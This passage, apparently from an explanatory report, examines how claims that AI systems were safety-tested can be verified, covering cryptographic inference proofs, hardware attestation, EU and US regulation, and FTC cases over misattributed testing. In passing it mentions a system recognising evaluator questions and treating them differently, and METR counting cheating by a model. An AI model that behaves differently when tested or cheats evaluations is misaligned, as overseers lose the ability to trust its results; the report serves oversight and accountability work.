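Here b is the number of columns in Y, and the row and column numbers start at 0. Suppose X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With z = 10, the left side is 19 + 220 + 4,300 + 50,000 = 54,539. The right side is (301 × 65) + (402 × 87), which is also 54,539. If the provider changed the 50 to 51, the left side would be 55,539 and the check would fail.

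In this small example, a wrong Y can pass for at most three values of z. Real systems choose z from such a large range that the chance of a wrong Y passing is negligible. They also derive z from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider cannot adjust Y to suit z. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps, while the check takes a few million. The proof also hides W, so the user sees only evidence that the two sides match.

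### From hundreds of hours to a few seconds

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, proposed using such proofs for benchmark results. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. Developers would prove that their model produced each output on a dataset and publish the proofs as a package, so that users would not have to take the scores on trust.

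Speed was the main obstacle to using mathematical proofs. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) wrote in *ZKTorch* that proving a single run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could take hundreds of hours with general-purpose proof systems. Faster systems existed, but each worked only for certain kinds of model. ZKTorch breaks a model into small standard operations, proves each with a method designed for it and merges the proofs. It supports 61 common types of layer and was up to six times faster than a general-purpose system.

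Wang's ZK-DeepSeek applied a similar approach to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It cuts large matrices into segments, proves each segment separately and merges the proofs until one remains. The final proof is the same size regardless of the model's size. But in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

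In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The amount of computation FlashProve needs depends mainly on the smaller number.

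*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a two-phase process. The provider first computes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. It can then answer requests as usual and prove them afterwards in batches. Proving a batch of 24 requests takes a little under four minutes on one H100 GPU, or about 110 tokens per second, compared with 17 tokens per second for a single request.

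Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes. A user can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights. The table sets these results beside earlier ones:

| Proof system | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems, according to Chen and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Could take hundreds of hours for one run |
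| Earlier proof of the same model as FlashProve's | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens, in batches |

The 14.3-hour figure comes from Anthropic's post, as reported in Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 5,000, but part of that may be due to different hardware. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* makes the same point about two other provers. It also says that one of them, Attestable, had by August published speeds that no outsider could reproduce. Anthropic released FlashProve's code, so others can repeat its measurements.

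The team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's main security properties in the proof language Lean. These proofs are strong evidence for the protocol but not for every part of the software. According to Pogorelec, the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

### Do such proofs still need years of research?

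In September 2026, two months before FlashProve's release, Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs of AI outputs as "requires R&D", which on his scale means that important components are missing and use is five to ten years away. He wrote that the proofs had been demonstrated on small models but took too much computation to use on the most advanced ones.

FlashProve has made that judgement out of date for short tests. If a safety benchmark had 1,000 questions, and each question and its answer together filled the 1,024 tokens that FlashProve allows, one GPU running at 110 tokens per second could generate proofs for the whole benchmark in about 2.6 hours. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and an auditor could check them in under five hours on one ordinary server. A developer could do this now for a suitable model.

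The judgement still holds for proving every answer a model gives its customers. Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it, so a host that needs 1,000 GPUs to serve a model would need at least 70,000 more to prove all its answers. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

The host could reduce this computation by proving only a random sample of its answers, which the customer would choose after the host had sent them. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the host's GPU time. If the host had used another model for 1% of answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the host could not prove. The statistical check described earlier needed five times as many queries.

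The limit of 1,024 tokens matters more for safety testing. It is enough for a short question and answer, but METR's tests of AI agents involve tasks that take a person many hours, and an attack on a chatbot can take dozens of messages. Even the clinic's assistant might exceed the limit after reading its system prompt, the patient's messages and a page of the calendar.

Constantin lists outside evaluators among the people who might use FlashProve, to confirm that they are testing the model that customers get. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), participants in a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI thought that proving which version of a model is running seemed feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would let an auditor or user check whether the model is still the one that third parties evaluated.

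### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Proof systems like FlashProve work with whole numbers, while AI companies normally run their models with floating-point numbers, which are rounded at each step. These systems therefore prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. Song points out that the two versions can produce different text when an answer is long, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. An honest host that served the floating-point version might then be unable to prove its own answer.

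As with the compressed models in Attestable Audits, the evidence is about a model closely related to the one in use. This mismatch also makes a missing proof hard to interpret. A customer who asked for 300 proofs and received 297 could not tell whether the host had cheated three times or had been unlucky with rounding. The host could remove this doubt by serving the whole-number version to everyone.

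Song, an independent researcher, proposes another solution, called FlashProve-Next. The provider first commits to the model as it actually runs, including its number formats, hidden system prompt and rule for choosing tokens. The provider then serves customers normally and records intermediate results. Afterwards, the system selects random pieces of the computation, and the provider proves that each is correct within the expected rounding error.

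If a share σ of the computation is wrong and the system samples k pieces, the chance that the provider escapes is:

P = (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song allows for a provider that retries until it gets a lucky sample. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be below one in a trillion. The system samples three sets of pieces, so a proof at this setting needs 315 samples.

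The weakness is the choice of threshold, σ. At the default of 0.5, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money change more than half of the computation, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of it wrong. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires 2,073 samples and costs about 6.6 times as much.

FlashProve-Next is at an earlier stage than FlashProve. In its main demonstration, proving a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about seven and a half minutes, and Song has not finished proving that the latest version keeps the weights secret. But its commitment covers the system prompt as well as the weights, so it comes closer to showing which system was tested.

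### Discarded runs

A developer can publish a genuine result and hide the others. Scores vary from run to run, so suppose that a model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test on any one run. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The developer could then publish only the passing run. Any signature, attestation or zero-knowledge proof of that run would still be valid. The developer could also do this by varying the system prompt or the test's settings between runs.

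Logging every run makes it harder for a developer to hide bad scores. In Attestable Audits, the secure area produces the signed result and publishes it to the transparency log. But the machine needs a network connection, and Schnabl and colleagues do not try to defend against someone who blocks it. A developer who could see a bad score before it reached the log could therefore block the connection and hold the score back.

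A log could close this gap by recording the start of each run as well as the result. Before each run, the secure area would register the hashes of the model and the test, then wait for the log to confirm the entry. Readers who found 20 starts and one result would know that 19 results were missing. The auditor could also announce in advance that a run without a result counts as a failure, which would remove the reason to interrupt one. Power cuts and software faults would still interrupt some runs, so the developer would need a way to explain them.

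No log can record runs that take place elsewhere. With a public benchmark, the developer could test the model on its own computers, adjust it until it passed and then carry out one official run. Attestable Audits reduces this risk by hiding the questions from the developer. Zero-knowledge proofs need a similar precaution, because the developer can run the model first and decide later which answers to prove. The auditor should therefore choose the questions after the developer has committed to the model, and require a proof for every answer.

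### Tests carried out by people

These systems all suit automatic benchmarks better than the kind of red teaming the clinic's supplier advertised. A hash cannot show how skilled the testers were, but secure hardware could still record what they did.

Bicakci designed such a record for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. For each application, an "attested evaluation bundle" combines hashes of the original document and of the text the model read, the versions of the model and the scoring rules, the time and the output. The hardware signs the whole bundle. An applicant who appeals can have an independent body check that the agency used the declared model on the unaltered application.

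A red team could use the same structure, making a bundle for each attack and having the testers sign the set. An auditor could then establish which snapshot and system prompt the conversations used and when they took place. The signatures would link the work to named people, but the auditor would still have to find out by ordinary means whether those people were experts, who paid them and whether they had ties to the developer.

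These records also cannot show that a test was good enough. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grants, where attestation shows that the right model processed the right document but not that the model's assessment was fair.

### Trust in the hardware's maker

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware, because the signature depends on that company's keys. In both Nitro prototypes, Amazon supplied the secure technology and also ran the servers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely, but it also puts the model's weights and the test questions on more systems, any of which could fail and expose them.

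Researchers have found weaknesses in secure hardware from several manufacturers, and the manufacturers exclude some kinds of attack from their guarantees. An attestation identifies the version of the software that started the secure area, so a reader can reject results from versions with known faults. If researchers find a fault after a test, the result may therefore lose its value even though the model has not changed.

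The main advantage of zero-knowledge proofs over attestation is that users do not have to trust a hardware maker. They do have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs, but with FlashProve they can inspect both.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on whom the customer suspects. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms, including secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, and found none adequate against a provider with a state's resources. The clinic faces a more ordinary risk, that a supplier has changed the model and nobody has compared it with the test report. Schnabl and colleagues note that their system also detects honest mistakes, such as mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version. Even imperfect hardware would probably have detected the change of snapshot in June, because nobody was trying to hide it.

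## What can regulators require and inspect?

No law requires the clinic's suppliers to give it signed test records or hardware attestations. A regulator depends less on goodwill because it can demand documents and fine a company that refuses. In December 2026 the European Union can order a developer to hand over its test records and open its model to inspection. American states mostly require developers to publish information about their testing, though Illinois will add annual audits in 2028. These laws focus on companies that train large models, so they cover the clinic's developer much better than the integrator that made the claim.

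### Two sets of documents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as amended by a 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus, treats a developer as the provider of a model and an integrator as the provider of an AI system built on it. In the European Commission's current text of the Act, *Article 53* requires a developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents up to date.

The first set describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the results of its evaluations. The developer provides it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

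The second set is for integrators and must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, such as the model's release date, licence, size and intended tasks, and the kinds of data used to train and test it. The list doesn't include evaluation results or the names of the testers, so the developer could supply every item without telling the clinic's supplier about the March red teaming.

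The general duty may still require more than the list. If the March experts found that the model readily gave dangerous medical advice, an integrator could hardly understand the model's limitations without knowing that. But the developer may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and the Article does not entitle deployers such as the clinic to any documents.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set unless their model poses a "systemic risk". Integrators that use smaller open models may therefore have only the public model card, which often omits basic information.

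### Extra duties for the largest models

A model counts as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The Act does not require an outsider to do this testing, but the annex reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the developer's file for the authorities to describe, where applicable, its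 arrangements for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". An official with the file should at least be able to tell whether outsiders took part.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A product that still runs on GPT-4o, for example, uses a model with this later deadline.

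### What the Code of Practice adds

A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that is more specific about testing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the Code's commitment that both the developer's own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test models. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies in another way.

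The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions to the promise. A developer need not use outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work. A developer's statement that it follows the Code is therefore not proof that outsiders tested its model.

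When evaluators take part, the developer must give them adequate access. The Institute's examples include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. Contracts like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block some of METR's conclusions, seem to conflict with that requirement, though a developer might reply that controlling publication is different from controlling what an evaluator concludes.

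The Code would help an investigator more than it would help a customer. A developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations, results and mitigations for at least ten years after releasing the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The developer has to publish only a summary of the risk assessment, only "if and insofar as necessary", and may remove sensitive commercial information.

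One model can exist in many versions, with different tools or safeguards. The Code also requires assessments to take account of both widely used versions and the most advanced ones, including those with few or no safeguards. This makes it harder for a developer to test one convenient version and ignore the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone tested the snapshot behind the clinic's assistant.

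### When does responsibility pass down the chain?

The clinic's supplier sells an assistant under its own name, so it is the provider of that system from the start. The European Commission's *Article 25* deals with companies that take over a provider's duties for a high-risk system, the category with the Act's strictest product rules. A deployer or distributor does so in any of three ways:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
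2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An assistant that only books appointments is probably not high-risk. If the clinic adapted it to decide which emergency patients to see first, the assistant would become high-risk and the clinic would become its provider. The software company would then have to give the clinic enough documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

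The clinic would lose that help if the software company had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The Article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model's developer. A provider could use that agreement to obtain test reports and learn of new snapshots. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for this kind of high-risk system until December 2027, so they don't yet help anyone check a claim.

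In the Commission's view, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. It then has to document only its changes and new training data. The Commission's guidelines on this are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Cursor's Composer 2 would probably exceed that threshold. A Cursor employee's estimate suggests that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing power. If so, Cursor used about three times as much as the base model had, or nine times the threshold.

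Most fine-tuning uses far less computation than the threshold at which a company takes on the duties of a model provider. But the amount of computation used is a poor guide to how far a company has changed the model's safety. A company could weaken a model's safety training through fine-tuning without taking on any of those duties.

### Demanding the records and testing the model

If the AI Office doubted the developer's account of the March red teaming, it could proceed in stages:

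1. It could open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.
2. The Commission could demand the documents required by the Act, and any other information it needed to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires such a demand to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
3. If the documents weren't enough, the AI Office could test the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission could also appoint independent experts to do so.

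The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows model testing to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The powers to demand documents and test models have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

In July 2026 the Commission set out how such tests would work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

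Officials with that access could answer questions that outside customers cannot. They could compute the hash of the weights on the server and compare it with the hash of a saved snapshot. They could also rerun an old test on the version in service to see whether the result still held.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off logs that could record the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the test. This removes one way for the developer to learn the test questions, though a system could still recognise them and treat them differently.

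When choosing experts, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The developer may object to the choice, and the Commission may end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

These powers let officials investigate particular cases, but they don't create a programme for checking every system card. Much of what officials obtain is confidential, so the clinic might never learn what they found. An integrator can lodge a complaint about a developer, so the clinic's supplier could report a model whose documents seemed wrong.

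Which regulator supervises a product also depends on who built the product and its underlying model. The European Commission's *Article 75* generally puts the AI Office in charge when the same company provides both. If an integrator built the product on another company's model, a national authority usually supervises the product. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for help, which must provide any relevant information within 30 days. This procedure would not cover an ordinary booking assistant.

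### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that require large developers of the most powerful models to publish both a framework for managing catastrophic risks and information about how they assessed their models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must disclose about outside testers | Compulsory independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The extent of their involvement | No |
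| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | How it uses them to assess risks | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in 2027 | The extent of their involvement | Yes, every year from 2028 |

A developer can usually meet such requirements without naming a tester. For example, it might write that two outside organisations assessed its model for biological risks. A customer reading this would not know whom to ask about the work.

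In California and New York, regulators receive the developer's account, but no independent auditor has to examine it. Illinois requires an independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law.

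The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the findings.

The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking or copying. The audit report must describe the audit's methods, the information examined, the auditors' conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. It must also list the people involved, and the lead auditor must sign it. Most existing evaluation reports leave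 out several of these details.

This audit checks compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test the model, but it could still expose a false claim of testing. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could catch a misattributed test by comparing the published summary with the contracts and test records, but would miss it by checking only that a summary exists.

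Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Yet the law exempts unredacted reports held by the agency or attorney general from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials might obtain some. The developer must describe its redactions and give the reasons for them, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

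Employees may know that a published account is wrong before any audit takes place. Illinois protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's law also protects whistleblowers and, according to Wilson Sonsini, lets covered employees sue over retaliation. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

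All three laws leave out most of what an ordinary customer wants to know. Illinois's audits cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They address risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An audit might examine whether the clinic's model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not whether the assistant could reveal a patient's appointment.

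### Health software and hiring tools

Some rules for particular industries address more directly who performed the testing. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, HTI-1, for developers of certified health record software. It covered predictive tools supplied with that software, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Developers had to give users access to a standard list of facts about each tool, including who conducted any external testing.

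The rule did not require external testing, and a developer could mark the information as unavailable. But the separate entry for the tester made it harder to obscure whether the developer or someone else had done the testing. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so a hospital should check the current rule before relying on them.

A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires independent testing of some automated hiring tools. Before using one to screen candidates, an employer must have a bias audit no more than a year old and publish a summary of it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The auditor cannot be anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool.

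Under the city's rules, a vendor can commission an audit for several employers using their combined records, but employers can rely on it only if they contributed their own data or have never used the tool before. This restriction matters because a tool may behave differently with another company's applicants, just as a model may behave differently with another integrator's prompt. The employer remains responsible for meeting the law's requirements even if the vendor arranged the audit.

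Compliance has been hard to check from outside. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found public audit reports from 18 of them. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city also relied heavily on complaints, though rejected applicants may not know that software was involved. Unless someone checks regularly, a legal duty to commission an audit is weak evidence that the audit exists.

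### Testing without the company's knowledge

Governments can also test products themselves. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, reported on its covert tests of chatbots. A covert tester gets the same product as ordinary users, including its system prompt and filters. If the company does not know who is testing, it cannot supply a better model or turn on extra safeguards for the test.

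The clinic's regulator could use the same approach to test whether a patient can persuade the assistant to disclose someone else's booking, provided it used test records rather than real patients' data. This would give direct evidence about the assistant in use, but an investigator would still need records and witnesses to establish whether the March red teaming took place. The test result also might no longer hold after the assistant's next update.

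### Should independent audits be compulsory?

Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risks to requiring them to show that their procedures work. It compares the new audits to those required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Independent audits are also under consideration at the federal level, according to DLA Piper, which cites the "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft circulated by two legislators from different parties.

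The best argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones require the company's invitation, as METR's work at Anthropic does, and companies with bad results have the most to gain from refusing an audit. A legal duty removes that choice. Common reporting requirements would also make developers easier to compare.

Opponents argue that audits could divert skilled people from safety work. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised a proposal to make developers report every six months on whether their safety policies were adequate and being followed. It predicted "redundant documentation" and proposed updates only when a model's risks changed substantially. The submission was about the EU's Code of Practice, but the same objection applies to an annual audit that repeats work a developer has already done.

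The cost of a full annual audit seems modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it could be prohibitive for a small integrator. The Illinois law avoids that problem by leaving integrators out. Extending it to cover the clinic's supplier would require a much cheaper kind of check.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection. The same submission argued that giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access, along with time, engineering support and computing power, would go far beyond existing norms. If a model's weights were stolen, the developer could lose its main asset and criminals could gain dangerous capabilities. On-site review reduces this risk, but auditors who cannot take notes or keep copies may struggle to support their conclusions later. Redactions can then leave the public with the auditors' signed opinion but little of the evidence for it.

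Methods for auditing AI safety are also immature. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has had far less time than accounting to develop them. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If a law based a pass or fail on such a measurement, the result could depend on an arbitrary choice by the auditor, and a company might present a pass as proof of safety.

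The immature science of AI safety is a good reason not to make auditors certify that a model is safe, but they should still check the test records. They can read the contract, contact the named testers and compare the model snapshot in the testers' report with the one on the server. The Illinois audit could include this work because it is mainly about compliance. How much it reveals will depend on whether auditors examine the underlying records or rely on the developer's summary.

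## What happens when a testing claim is false?

The laws on large AI models don't cover the clinic's supplier, but older advertising rules apply to almost any seller. In the United States, a company that says its product has passed a test must already have the evidence when it makes the claim. Regulators have used this rule against several AI companies, including one that advertised another developer's test results. Those cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The largest lawsuits against AI developers are still pending.

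### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a case against the drug company Pfizer, it warned that advertisers would break the law by making a claim without a "reasonable basis". According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, this applied whether or not the claim was true.

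A policy statement by the FTC (1984) explains why making a factual claim about a product without grounds is deceptive in itself. Customers assume that the company has grounds for the claim, and they would rely on it less if they knew there were none.

If an advertisement says "tests prove", the company must have at least the level of proof it advertises. For example, a company that says two out of three doctors recommend its pain reliever must have a reliable survey with that result, according to an FTC guide reproduced in FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company must also be able to support what the advertisement reasonably implies. If the advertisement mentions no particular proof, the FTC decides how much is needed by considering factors such as the consequences of a false claim, the cost of testing and what experts think is adequate.

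An investigation can therefore begin with the company's files:

1. The FTC works out what the claim tells a reasonable customer.
2. It privately asks the company for its evidence. If necessary, it sends a civil investigative demand, a formal order to produce documents.
3. It compares the evidence the company held on the date of the claim with the evidence the claim led customers to expect.

The FTC must show that a deceptive claim matters to customers' decisions, but it need not prove that the claim injured anyone, according to an outline by the FTC lawyer Lesley Fair (2019). This makes it easier for the agency to challenge false AI safety claims, because the harm being tested for may be rare or hard to trace to one product.

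A company breaks the law if it has no reasonable basis for a testing claim when it makes the claim, even if it commissions a test after receiving a letter from the FTC. The FTC may consider the later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be.

If the clinic's supplier were American, the FTC could ask it for evidence to support the claim that "our assistant has been red-teamed by independent experts". The supplier could produce only the developer's system card, which covers the model alone. A reasonable customer would probably expect the whole product to have been tested, so the FTC could bring a case even if the assistant had never revealed a patient's appointment.

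### Workado's borrowed accuracy figure

The real case most similar to the clinic's involves a claim about accuracy rather than safety. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. The company said on its website that the tool "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated".

The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces this figure to students in Norway. For an undergraduate thesis, they trained a model to recognise academic abstracts written by ChatGPT. They put the model on Hugging Face and published their test results. Workado built its product on the model without training, adjusting or testing it.

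| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text, the figure Workado used | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose, so the two lower figures were the relevant ones. Workado also advertised that the tool could detect text from Claude and Bard, but the students had not used text from either in training.

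The students' test was real, and Workado used the model they had tested. The claim failed because the 98.3% figure applied to a different kind of text. By bringing the case, the FTC made clear that it holds a company responsible for a claim it repeats, even if the figure is genuine and another party published it.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025. The order, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), requires Workado to keep records for any future claim about how well its detection tools work. These must include the test protocol, the data and their sources, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, and an explanation of why the test data suit the product's expected uses. Workado must also keep any test result that contradicts the claim.

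Customers may never see this file, since they have to ask Workado for it, while the FTC can demand it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a further duty to post a statement about the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. However, the order text refers to such a provision by title without containing it, and the announcement of the final order doesn't list it.

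### DoNotPay's missing tests

DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* quotes its claim that the service could "generate perfectly valid legal documents". Both phrases are claims about quality that a company would need evidence to support, though neither mentions a test.

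The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. According to the complaint, as quoted by Gizmodo, employees had not tested the documents and advice produced by most of those features.

DoNotPay also misattributed a favourable review. Its website credited the Los Angeles Times with praise that, according to the FTC, came from a section of the newspaper's site where high school students publish their own writing. Readers would have given the praise less weight if they had known who wrote it.

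### Evolv's "fully independent" tester

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people who walk through them. In 2021 it let the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, test its scanner.

NCS4's public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. Its private report gave the scanner only 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The scanner missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, or about ten times. That sample is too small to give a precise failure rate, but ten misses are enough to disprove a claim that the scanner detects all weapons.

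The research firm IPVM obtained the private report through a public records request, after NCS4 released it by mistake, according to WCNC Charlotte. IPVM also obtained emails showing that Evolv employees had used "tracked changes" to delete the low score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 told the BBC that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used the feature to collect feedback. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions, but said publishing such details would show people how to get weapons past the scanners.

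Evolv marketed the work as "third party validation" by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC challenged this wording in the second count of its complaint, separately from Evolv's claims about the scanner's performance. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegations that Evolv did not disclose helping to design the experiment, working with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report and sponsoring lunches at NCS4's conferences. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* also alleges that the research was secretly paid for.

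The case shows that a regulator can treat a statement about the tester's independence as a claim that needs its own evidence. A customer who called NCS4 would have learned that it had carried out the test, but not necessarily how far Evolv had been involved.

Evolv misattributed testing of its weapons scanner in Britain. In a February 2024 press release, it named the UK's National Protective Security Authority among testers that had found the scanner "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons". The BBC found that the authority does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then said that an independent company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner using the authority's standards. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Metrix NDT confirmed it had run tests but told the BBC it was "not correct to say we 'validated'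 the system".

In the same press release, Evolv presented a designation from the US Department of Homeland Security as recent "third party testing". According to the BBC article reposted by 21st Century Chronicle, Evolv later changed this wording too, because the department had evaluated existing evidence rather than running a new test. In both cases, Evolv had credited a government body with work that other organisations did.

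Evolv settled with the FTC in November 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company disagrees with the allegations and says the FTC did not challenge "the fundamental effectiveness of our technology".

### A supplier's technology, an error rate and an audit

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a related case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had not disclosed that all its units in commercial use initially ran on speech recognition owned and operated by another company. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case concerned disclosure rather than testing, but buyers who don't know whose technology a product uses can't look for that technology's tests,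 as with Cursor's Composer 2.

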